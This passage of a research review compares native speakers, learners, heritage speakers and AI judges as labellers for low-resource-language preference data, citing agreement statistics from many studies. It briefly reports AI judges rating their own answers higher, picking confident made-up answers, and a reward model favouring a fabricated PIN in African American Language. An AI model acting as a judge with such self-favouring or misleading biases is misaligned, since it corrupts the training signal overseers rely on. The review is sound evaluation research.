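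Being a native speaker isn't enough to produce consistent ratings either. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) concerns a Tibeto-Burman language of north-east India. Three people rated 50 translations from 1 to 5: a linguist who specialises in the structure of Kokborok, a native speaker who researches the language, and a native speaker without training. The linguist and the researcher reached a kappa of 0.67 on fluency. The untrained speaker's kappa was 0.11 with the linguist and 0.02 with the researcher.

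The untrained speaker may have used the scale differently, a problem that could largely be avoided by asking her to choose the better of two translations. Her average fluency score was 3.54 and the researcher's was 3.80, so someone looking only at the averages would have thought they broadly agreed.

### One native speaker, one learner and six models

Yoo and colleagues suggested Irish as a language where learners could help, because it has more than a million learners and few daily speakers. McInerney and colleagues tested one learner on a task much closer to preference labelling. They had six AI models each write a question and answer in Irish about passages from the Irish parliament and Wikipedia. Judges then saw the output of two models, with the names hidden, and had to choose the one with the stronger grammar and coherence. If unsure, they were to go by grammar.

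The judges were an L1 speaker of Ulster Irish, an L2 speaker with a self-assessed level of B2, and a group of three AI models whose most common answer counted as the group's. Each person made 120 comparisons, eight for each pair of models being compared, and the AI group made 600. McInerney and colleagues turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which also connects reward scores to preferences.

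| Model | L1 speaker | L2 speaker | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Both people put the same model first. To compare the rest of the order, one can use Spearman's rank correlation, which, as James explains, measures whether two judges put items in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones:

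ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Going down the table, the L1 and L2 speakers' ranks differ by 0, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4 places. The squares add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/210, or about −0.09. Between the L1 speaker and the AI group, ρ is about 0.09, and between the L2 speaker and the AI group it is about 0.03.

With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so none of these figures is strong evidence. The agreement on first place is also weak evidence, since two random rankings would agree on it one time in six. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two people's rankings of the other five models have a correlation of −0.9, almost a complete reversal. This figure deserves little weight because the model to leave out was chosen after seeing the results, but it shows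 that two people can agree on the best model and still disagree strongly about the rest.

The individual choices are stronger evidence than the rankings because there were 120 of them. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, agreement between the native speaker and the learner was close to chance. If kappa was near zero, the margin of error with 120 comparisons is about ±0.18, so even moderate agreement between these two people is unlikely. In that version, McInerney and colleagues conclude that neither learners nor AI models should replace native speakers of Irish, but acknowledge how few people took part.

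A second native speaker might have disagreed with the first as much as the learner did. A speaker from Munster or Connacht could prefer different forms, and the models' answers may often have been too close in quality for anyone to choose consistently. When an AI had written one good and one deliberately bad response, the same native speaker almost always preferred the good one. The native speaker's ranking of the models is slight evidence that they were responding to real differences. It placed the three companies' flagship models above all three cheaper ones, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The learner ranked two of the flagships last.

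McInerney and colleagues wanted to pick one model to translate their training data, and they would have made the same choice relying on the learner alone. The learner would not have been good enough if they had wanted preference labels to train on, because those labels would have been almost unrelated to the native speaker's.

### Heritage speakers and speakers of another dialect

A project that can't find enough native speakers may recruit heritage speakers, who grew up with the language at home in a country where most people speak another. They usually understand the language far better than learners do, but they can also miss errors. In *Effects of markedness in gender processing in Italian as a heritage language*, heritage speakers judged whether Italian sentences were correct. They accepted more than 90% of the correct sentences, but caught only 72% of the errors that paired a masculine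 noun with a feminine adjective and 52% of those that paired a feminine noun with a masculine adjective. Speakers in Italy scored above 90% throughout.

Majority voting would do little to improve detection of the second kind of error. If three heritage speakers each had an independent 52% chance of catching it, the majority would catch it 53% of the time. For the first kind, voting would raise the detection rate from 72% to 81%. However, the participants saw one sentence at a time, and errors may be easier to spot in pairwise judging, where the correct form could appear next to the error.

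The gap also depends on the grammatical feature being tested. *Being a heritage speaker matters* tested Italian verbs that didn't match their subjects, and found that heritage speakers caught 85% to 90% of the errors, compared with at least 95% for speakers in Italy. A project would therefore learn more about labellers by giving them a short test on the errors models make in the language than by asking whether they are heritage speakers.

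*Heritage Speakers as Part of the Native Language Continuum* objects to treating heritage speakers as deficient native speakers. It compared heritage speakers of Greek, Russian, Turkish and German with monolinguals, and found that monolinguals also used forms that grammars leave out. In some respects, the monolinguals varied more among themselves than the heritage speakers did. This weakens the case for excluding heritage speakers from judging casual messages. It doesn't much weaken the case for excluding them from judging a chatbot that has to write formal Italian, where a wrong adjective ending is still an error.

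Native speakers who use a lot of English raise a related problem. In *English Adjectives and Estonian Nouns*, Estonians judged sentences that combined the two. Those with more knowledge of English and more exposure to it found all the sentences more acceptable. Such judges may also be more tolerant of translationese, and for many small languages nearly every available judge is bilingual. Before comparing labels, the project has to decide whether this tolerance is a mistake or a sign that the language is changing.

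Researchers can make part of that decision when they write the instructions. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, asked native and non-native listeners to rate speech. The listeners took accent strength into account when rating naturalness. The researchers suggest defining naturalness as sounding human and choosing raters who have more experience of the accent. "More natural" is also ambiguous for written responses, where it could mean more like a person or more like a local.

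Even native speakers of a language can be the wrong judges for a text in a dialect they don't know. Arabic has over 420 million native speakers, but its dialects aren't always mutually intelligible. *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) compared annotators' sarcasm labels with labels from the people who wrote the texts. Annotators tended to do better on their own dialect and on others they knew.

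*Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) tested for the same effect in 15 datasets whose makers had assigned texts to Arabic speakers at random. A model scored each sentence from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal. In eight of the 12 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment and hate speech, annotators were clearly less likely to agree unanimously as the text became more dialectal. The researchers didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they couldn't confirm that unfamiliarity with the dialect was the cause.

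Annotators could sometimes agree without understanding the whole comment. All three labelled one strongly dialectal comment as hate speech, but Keleg and colleagues point out that it contained the standard Arabic for "you insect", which is enough to guess the label from. Agreement fell most consistently for texts that most annotators considered neutral or inoffensive, perhaps because a person has to understand the whole text to be sure nothing in it is offensive. Choosing the more natural of two replies resembles this harder case, since a single insult can't reveal the answer.

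They advise sending strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of that dialect and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest. In six of the datasets, more than half the texts were close enough to standard Arabic for any Arabic speaker to label. A preference project could similarly give learners the pairs in which one response is factually wrong or ignores the request, and give native-speaker experts the pairs that differ mainly in wording. Someone would first have to sort the pairs, and learners can't be relied on to recognise which ones they can't judge.

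## Studies of agreement between AI judges and native speakers

An AI judge will compare any two responses and give a judgment in any language, even one it understands poorly. To test how reliable these judgments are, researchers have an AI and native speakers assess the same outputs and measure how often they agree. Published agreement rates range from barely above chance to 99%, partly because the studies asked people to do very different tasks.

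### GPT-4 in ten Indian languages

The largest comparison, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, now an old model, as its judge. It tested 30 language models in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language: five about health, five about money and ten about local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

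Native speakers working for Karya, an Indian data company, judged the answers on their phones. They compared 21,690 pairs of answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. They also scored 2,880 answers individually for language quality, task success and made-up content. Three people judged each item, and GPT-4 judged each item once. This produced about 90,000 human judgements and about 30,000 from GPT-4. The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa.

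| | Between native speakers | Native speakers and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairs, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Single answers, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Single answers, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Single answers, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The table overstates how close GPT-4 comes to a native speaker on pairs, where its kappa is 0.49 and the native speakers' kappa with each other is 0.54. The right-hand column compares GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three people, which is more reliable than any one person's. If there were no ties and everyone's mistakes were independent, three people whose kappa with each other is 0.54 would each be right on 87% of pairs, and their majority on 95%. A fourth, equally accurate person would reach a kappa of 0.66 with that majority. A judge with a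 kappa of 0.49 would be right on 77% of pairs and make about 1.7 times as many mistakes as one native speaker. These numbers are only a rough guide because the real task allowed ties.

GPT-4 agreed with people much less when it scored one answer at a time than when it compared two. It tended to give higher scores than people did, which distorts single scores but cancels out when both answers in a pair are overrated. People also found comparing pairs easier, partly because scoring a single answer meant looking things up online to check for made-up content.

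Agreement between AI and native speakers on single answers was lowest in Bengali and Odia. Native speakers agreed with each other about as well in those languages as in the others, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low agreement with AI. When comparing pairs of answers, GPT-4 did worst in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Bengali is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, so a large number of speakers doesn't guarantee a good AI judge.

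GPT-4 agreed with people more closely on how to rank the models than on individual verdicts. Watts and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For pairwise judging, tau averaged 0.76, so the rankings agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs. For single answers, tau averaged 0.65 and was only 0.43 in Bengali.

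GPT-4's choices between Marathi answers were among the furthest from people's, yet its ranking of the models was close to theirs (tau = 0.82). Each model's rank is based on more than 200 comparisons, so many wrong choices can cancel out. A judge can also rank models correctly by recognising the fuller answers that stronger models write, but that ability is little help with preference pairs from a single model, like the two Irish replies about Waterford.

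### Too generous in one study, too harsh in another

When GPT-4 made mistakes in the Indian languages, it was mostly too lenient. It gave higher marks than people did for language and for success at the task, and it was worse at detecting grammatical mistakes and made-up facts. When people thought that both answers in a pair contained made-up content, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. It also ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than people did. Watts and colleagues note that Hada and colleagues had already observed high scores from AI judges in two papers from 2024. One of them, *METAL*, tested AI-judged summaries in ten languages.

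A more recent study, *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026), built AI tutors that teach African languages to English speakers. Native speakers and GPT-5.2 both scored 100 samples of tutoring in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Lingala, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Yoruba and Zulu. In contrast to the earlier finding, the native speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most of the four criteria. The gap was widest for teaching quality and for linguistic and cultural accuracy, and narrower for coherence and naturalness. There was more disagreement in Yoruba and Zulu than in the other languages.

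Belay and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may underrate teaching quality and miss cultural nuance. But they compare average scores and report no kappa, so it isn't clear how often the native speakers preferred the same answers as GPT-5.2 or as each other.

One likely reason why some AI judges are too generous and others too harsh is that AI judges keep to the middle of the scale, so the direction of their error depends on whether a study's outputs are weak or strong. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, three native speakers of Bashkir rated 100 AI-written texts, with alphas between 0.69 and 0.77. Their average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while those of three small AI judges ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. If both groups scored the same models lowest and highest, the AI judges gave the worst model about 0.7 points too much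 and the best one about 0.9 points too little.

The outputs in the two larger studies fit this explanation. Many of the models in the Indian study were small and open, and some of their answers were gibberish. The African samples mostly explained things in English and came from a test set built on dialogues by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model.

An extreme case comes from *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026). One annotator and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same 1,238 responses from seven models. The annotator's average was 0.05 on each of two criteria, so at least 94% of the responses got a zero. Gemini's averages were 0.57 and 0.51. The two scores were within one point for 88% and 92% of responses, but a judge that gave every response a zero would have matched the annotator's exact score at least 94% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small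 ones, was only 0.11 and 0.10. The annotator may have been unusually strict, but this can't be checked without another person's scores.

Results for Arabic are similar but less dramatic. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with people's scores for translations into Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic. The average difference was mostly under one point. It was larger for Qwen3-8B, which translated worse than the other two models. The differences are absolute values, so they don't show whether the judge scored Qwen's translations too high or too low.

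The scoring instructions probably contributed as well. In the tutoring study, GPT-5.2 could give only 1, 3, 5 or 7, and a 7 for teaching quality required a clear explanation, several examples and something for the learner to practise. An AI may apply that wording literally and take off two points for a missing exercise, while a native speaker may give the same answer full marks because it is correct and useful. The native speakers were also checking that the dataset was good enough to use, which may have encouraged them to score generously.

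A tendency to choose middle ratings can't explain all the disagreement between AI judges and humans. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) had AI judges and human experts rate the accuracy of AI-written code comments. When experts rated a comment partly correct, the judges most often rated it incorrect, though judges that favor middle ratings should agree with experts most on these comments.

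A general tendency to score high or low does not by itself change preference labels, because adding half a point to every response leaves the better one ahead. Overlooking grammatical mistakes is more harmful because it inflates the scores of only the responses that contain them. A judge that compresses the differences between scores also makes small random variations more likely to decide the winner. At the rate in the Bashkir study, a one-point difference between two responses shrinks to less than 0.4.

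### Approving an AI's scores

Agreement is highest for Wolof, which has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026), three Wolof speakers checked AI judges' scores for 450 responses. They accepted 95% of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99% from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The speakers saw the AI's score and said whether they agreed with it. This is an easier test for the AI than the Indian study, where people gave their own verdicts, because seeing a score can bias readers towards it. Someone who would have given a 3 may not object to a 4.

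In the same project, two native speakers independently rated 50 translations into Wolof from 1 to 5. They gave exactly the same score 64% of the time for meaning and 68% of the time for quality of language. Their scores were within one point of each other 88% of the time for meaning and 100% of the time for quality of language. So if the speakers who checked the AI's scores accepted any within a point of their own, they would have accepted roughly 95% of another native speaker's scores too. They might also have accepted 95% of the scores from a mediocre judge that stayed near the middle of the scale. Rating translations isn't the same as rating answers, but the comparison is a good reason not to read 95% as near-perfect agreement.

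Lecorvé and colleagues use the AI's scores to compare models, but don't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. They also ran a blind test in which 12 Wolof-speaking annotators compared the outputs of five models on nine tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project's own model, Wolof-Qwen3-8B, was close behind, followed by Oolel, an earlier Wolof model. Qwen3-8B, the model the project had started from, came last by a wide margin. Flash had also been the AI judge for Wolof, but an AI's preference for its own work can't explain this result, because the judges here were human annotators who didn't know which model they were reading.

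The blind test and the automatic scores agree on large differences but less well on small ones. Both put Qwen3-8B far below the other models at writing Wolof. Annotators rated the project's model slightly above Oolel for quality of Wolof, while the automatic scores for generating text put Oolel slightly ahead. The two comparisons covered different tasks, and only some of the automatic scores came from an AI judge. The paper doesn't report how often Gemini would have chosen the same output as the annotators in individual pairs, which people collecting preference labels need to know.

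### English, Korean and Chinese

AI judges have usually done better in languages with plenty of digital text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a 2023 test in English in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested three languages with the same method. They were studying how safety training makes models less helpful, so each pair of answers had one from a safety-trained model and one from the same model with its refusals disabled. The questions sounded risky but were harmless. GPT-5-mini and one native speaker of each language picked the more helpful answer, or called a tie, in about 100 pairs. The speakers didn't see GPT-5-mini's choices.

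Cohen's kappa between the native speaker and GPT-5-mini was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. With 100 pairs the margin of error is roughly ±0.15, so these are effectively the same result. When neither called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether the two answers were tied.

The task suited an AI judge, partly because some of the safety-trained answers were refusals, and a judge doesn't need a feel for style to notice that an answer refuses a harmless request. For cases where both models answered, Yoon and colleagues had another AI label the reasons for the verdicts. The most common were practical detail and coverage. A native speaker of Chinese might well agree with an AI about those but disagree about wording.

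*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison for Chinese, in which three native-speaking PhD students and six AI models judged the same 300 pairs of answers. Each AI judged every pair in both orders, and its scores were averaged. Agreement between two students ranged from 77% to 80% of pairs, and agreement between a student and an AI ranged from 74% to 90%.

The 90% is the highest agreement among 18 pairings of a student with an AI. These pairings average 83%, compared with 78% between students. If chance agreement was 50%, these averages correspond to kappas of about 0.66 and 0.57. An AI can agree with people more than they agree with each other without having better taste, because it can make fewer careless mistakes than they do.

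Agreement with the AIs varied a lot between students. One student agreed with the six AIs on 87% of pairs on average, and another on 78%. A study with one annotator could have reported either figure. The Igbo result and all three GPT-5-mini kappas each rely on a single annotator, so they could also have been different with another annotator.

Jin and colleagues had also tried asking AIs to score each answer separately, but the AIs often gave slightly different answers the same score. This supports the finding from India that AI judges are more useful when they compare answers in pairs.

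### Language, task, judge or sample

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. The percentages, kappas and correlations measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Languages and task | Items | People | AI judge | Agreement between people | Agreement of people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Indian, pairs | 21,690 | 3 per item | GPT-4 | Kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.49 |
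| Ten Indian, scores | 2,880 | 3 per item | GPT-4 | Kappa 0.49 | Kappa 0.31 |
| Ten African, scores | 100 per language | Not given | GPT-5.2 | Not given | Averages only |
| Wolof, approval of scores | 450 | 3 in all | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Not given | 95% and 99% |
| Bashkir, scores | 100 | 3 | Three small models | Alpha 0.69 to 0.77 | Correlation 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Igbo, scores | 1,238 | 1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | Kappa 0.10 and 0.11 |
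| English, Korean and Chinese, pairs | About 100 per language | 1 per language | GPT-5-mini | None | Kappa 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Chinese, pairs | 300 | 3 | Six models | 77% to 80% | 74% to 90% |

The rows differ in task, judge and output quality as well as language, so comparing the bottom two with the rest is not enough to conclude that AI judges fail in languages with little data. The best evidence about language comes from studies that kept the task and the judges the same.

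*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used three AI judges to decide whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. The judges agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but in Igbo they did notably worse and their accuracy varied more. Telling compliance from refusal is one of the simplest judging tasks, so difficulty with the language itself is a plausible cause. The weak results in Bengali, compared with other Indian languages, are similar evidence.

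The task can matter at least as much as the language. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, every AI judge had a weighted kappa just below 0.3 with human experts on the accuracy of code comments in Chinese. GPT-5-mini reached 0.65 in Chinese when it compared the helpfulness of two answers. The two kinds of kappa aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in formula is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The judges also did unexpectedly badly on code comments in English, so plenty of training data in a language doesn't ensure good judgments on a hard task.

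The choice of AI judge made fairly little difference in the Chinese pairs. Each AI's average agreement with the three students was between 79% and 84%, while each student's average agreement with the AIs varied more, from 78% to 87%. But all six AIs were large models for their time. The Bashkir judges had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger model might have done much better on the same texts.

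Newer judges may also do better, but the evidence is thin. The table lists only averages for GPT-5.2, its most recent judge. Wiyono and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received near-total approval in Wolof, in a blind comparison in Indonesian, and it matched native speakers' preferences in 74% of pairs. None of these studies measured how often a frontier model from 2026 picks the same response as a native speaker of a low-resource language.

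How often an AI judge is right also depends on how many pairs in the sample are close. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and on 65% of close ones. It would be right 89% of the time if four pairs in five were clear, but only 71% of the time if four in five were close. The Chinese answers came from a pool of 65 models, the largest of which had nearly 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so one answer was probably clearly better in many of the pairs. Developers often need to compare two replies from the same model, which would be closer in quality.

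The gap between better-resourced and low-resource languages is probably real, but these figures are not enough to determine its size. Measuring it would require the same judge, the same kind of pairs and at least two native speakers in every language.

### Fluency, facts and culture

An overall agreement figure also mixes aspects that an AI may judge well with aspects that it judges badly. For Bashkir texts, the AI judges' scores correlated moderately with native speakers' scores on grammar, less on coherence (0.33), and hardly at all on the correctness of the Bashkir. The judges may have been able to tell that a text was coherent but not whether a Bashkir speaker would accept it.

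GPT-5.2 and native speakers agreed relatively well on naturalness in the African tutoring samples, which seems to contradict this. But a tutor that teaches Amharic to English speakers writes mostly in English, so much of the text that GPT-5.2 scored for naturalness was English. The gap with native speakers was among the widest on linguistic and cultural accuracy, which depends more on the African language.

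The clearest result on factual quality is that GPT-4 tended to pick a winner between two answers that people thought were both made up. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to be misled when an answer sounded confident. A preference label from such a pair teaches a model which false answer sounds better. A tie would have been a more useful label, and native speakers chose it nearly half the time.

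Agreement was lower on cultural questions in every study that separated them out. In the Indian study, GPT-4's kappa with people fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when comparing pairs of answers to questions about local culture, and from 0.37 to 0.24 when rating single answers. People also agreed with each other less on these questions, but with smaller drops in kappa of 0.07 for pairs and 0.02 for single answers.

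*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) set a harder task: marking passages in AI-generated stories and putting each in a category. The researchers ran the AI judge three times on stories for Hausa, isiXhosa, Kikuyu, Luo and Xichangana speakers, and its markings were consistent between runs, with an average F1 of 0.78 out of 1. Compared with people's markings, its F1 was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa when a match had to be exact. When matches were counted much more loosely, these scores rose to 0.46 and 0.41.

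People's markings also varied more than the AI's did, so some of the mismatch may come from the people. Still, the popular shortcut of running a judge twice, which is easy and needs no native speakers, only shows whether the judge is consistent. In the Indian study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when researchers swapped the order of the answers, but its kappa with native speakers was only 0.49.

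### Errors that all point one way

High agreement overall can hide a small group of pairs on which the judge is nearly always wrong. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 pairs. In 900 of them the responses differ mainly in content. In the other 100 they differ mainly in wording, and the expert always prefers the natural response to the one that sounds translated. Now compare two AI judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
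|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the expert on content pairs | 90% | 98% |
| Agrees with the expert on wording pairs | 90% | 18% |
| Agrees overall | 90% | 90% |

If chance agreement is 50%, both judges have a kappa of 0.8, which is higher than any kappa in the studies above. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fitted Judge A's choices on the wording pairs would score natural wording about 2.2 points higher than translated wording, while one that fitted Judge B's choices would score natural wording about 1.5 points lower. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model would push the language model towards translationese. More labels from Judge B would reduce the random error in the reward model's scores but not the bias towards translated wording.

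The published comparisons can't rule out a judge like B, because none reports agreement separately for pairs that differ mainly in wording. There is reason to suspect one, since GPT-4 was worse than native speakers at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages, and Watts and colleagues noticed that people tended to prefer friendlier answers in colloquial language. A judge that missed both the grammatical mistakes and the friendly, colloquial language would repeatedly make the same kind of error.

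A vote among AI judges, like a vote among learners, can't remove mistakes that they share. In the Chinese comparison, two AIs agreed on 93% of pairs on average, far more often than two students did. That agreement could reflect good judgement or a shared preference for stiff or translated wording. Native speakers could expose such a preference if they judged enough pairs that differ mainly in wording, but a random sample of 300 in the example above would contain only about 30 of them.

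## Controlled tests of what changes an AI judge's verdict

A controlled test changes one thing, such as the language of an answer, and records whether an AI judge's verdict changes. Many of these tests need no new labels from native speakers, which makes them attractive where such speakers are scarce.

### The same answer in many languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five AI judges parallel questions and answers in 25 languages in total. The tasks were reading questions, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue. Every answer was a reference answer from a published dataset, so the right verdict was always "correct". In a second version, the judges gave scores from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well each judge's verdicts agreed across languages, treating each language as a separate rater.

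They report an average kappa of about 0.3. Their results for each judge and task average lower, at 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for scores. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall, averaging 0.34 on the correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

These low kappas can come from very different behaviour. Kappa can stay low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) met this problem in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* when scoring reference answers themselves. The table shows this problem for GPT-3.5. The first and last rows are Fu and Liu's results, and the middle rows follow from them.

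| GPT-3.5 as judge | Reading questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers it accepted | 97.7% | 56.1% |
| Matching verdicts expected by chance | 95.4% | 50.8% |
| Matching verdicts between two languages | 96.1% | 59.4% |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The kappas are almost the same, but GPT-3.5 was a very consistent judge of reading answers and a very inconsistent judge of summaries.

If the right verdict is the same in every language, a judge that gives different verdicts in two languages must be wrong in one of them. Its average error rate across the two languages is therefore at least half its rate of disagreement. GPT-3.5's verdicts on summaries differed between languages about 41% of the time, so at least 20% of them had to be wrong. The actual error rate was 44%, because GPT-3.5 often rejected the same good summary in both languages. A low rate of disagreement therefore doesn't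 show that a judge is accurate.

Fu and Liu also found that judges' verdicts matched their English verdicts more closely in European languages than in others. For reading questions in Spanish and German, the kappa with English was between 0.30 and 0.61, while for maths in Telugu it fell as low as 0.002. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 was more consistent than the 72-billion one on translations. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, had no clear advantage either. Asking GPT-4o to explain its scores raised its kappa on reading questions slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32.

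They recommend a majority vote of three open models for developers who don't know which model to trust. The vote was more consistent than the least consistent model in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the most consistent model in only two.

### The language of the instructions

A developer also has to decide whether to write the judge's instructions in English or in the language of the responses. Mehrabi and colleagues tested both options in a comparison of nine ways of prompting four open models in 27 languages. Translating the instructions raised the average score that Gemma 3 gave the same answers by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of these changes.

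To find out which instructions were better, Mehrabi and colleagues compared the judges' scores with people's ratings of about 12,500 machine translations involving African languages. Translating the instructions raised Gemma's correlation with people's ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22, so the best prompt for one judge could make another judge worse. Asking judges to reason step by step gave the steadiest scores across languages, but it didn't consistently give the best match with people's ratings.

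### Shifted scores and mixed pairs

Some judges give higher scores in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges and four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. The AI judges' average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point out of five, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. Among the reward models, languages with a smaller share of web text tended to get higher average scores (rank correlation −0.81).

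The same models usually picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time. The shifts therefore matter less for preference labels than for a developer who keeps every response above a fixed score. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of responses that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse response agreed that it does. A reward model gave that response −4.5 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.6 in Ukrainian, above it.

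Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that models gave higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but the language still affected scores after they controlled for uncertainty. Correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the gap in acceptance by 61% on average. The constant has to be measured for each judge, because several earlier studies found the opposite bias, with higher scores for languages that have more text.

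*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, tested pairwise judging with 11,478 multiple-choice questions that translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, had to choose between the right answer and a wrong one. They did best in European languages, less well in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them scored close to chance. Missing knowledge can't explain most of this gap, because the questions were the same in every language. The gap was smallest in subjects such as maths and engineering, and largest in psychology, business and economics.

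They also had judges compare an answer in English with one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges still favoured the English answer. When it was in the other language, Aya Expanse almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the other language. This could matter if a model sometimes slips into English when a user writes in Irish. A judge like Aya might prefer the English answer, and training on its labels would make the model slip into English more often.

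### Using disagreement to improve the judge

Comparing a judge's verdicts across languages can also help it find its own mistakes. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had a judge translate each question and answer into several languages and give a verdict and a reason in each. If the verdicts conflicted, the judge was given all the verdicts and reasons and tried again, repeating this for up to three rounds until the verdicts agreed.

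On a test of cause and effect in 11 languages, this raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 85.5% to 88.6% and its kappa across languages from 0.18 to 0.27. GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount. The accuracy of a much smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, rose from 58.6% to 63.4%, with larger gains in languages with less data, including Quechua and Haitian Creole. The reasons seem to have mattered, because a simple majority vote across languages lowered the small judge's accuracy to 49%.

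Accuracy peaked after three rounds, but consistency kept rising when Fu and Lu allowed more. They had correct labels to measure accuracy against. A developer without labels would have seen only the rising consistency and might have kept adding rounds.

The method has a more basic limitation for preference data, because translation can erase differences in wording. When a judge translates the two Irish replies about Waterford into English, *moilligh síos* and *maolaigh ar do luas* can both become "slow down", and the wrong pronoun disappears. The other tests described so far have much the same limitation. They keep the meaning constant across languages and measure whether the judge recognises a right answer or a better response, so they reveal little about how well it judges wording.

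*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares machine-translated text with text written by people. GPT-4o's bias towards the machine translations was minimal in high-resource languages but much more severe in low-resource ones. Judges tended to favour the text to which a language model assigned a higher probability, and machine translation often produces predictable wording.

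This suggests that a judge could be right about content and usually wrong about wording. The test needs no new labels because it assumes that the human text is better. That's reasonable on average, but people sometimes write clumsily, and native speakers would have to read the pairs to find out how often the machine translation was better.

### African American Language and standard English

A judge may also do worse on a dialect of a language it otherwise handles well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and rewrote them with rule-based software. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

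All 17 models picked the preferred response less often in the rewritten versions. The drop averaged four percentage points, reached seven at most, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model favoured the refusal in standard English but a made-up PIN in African American Language.

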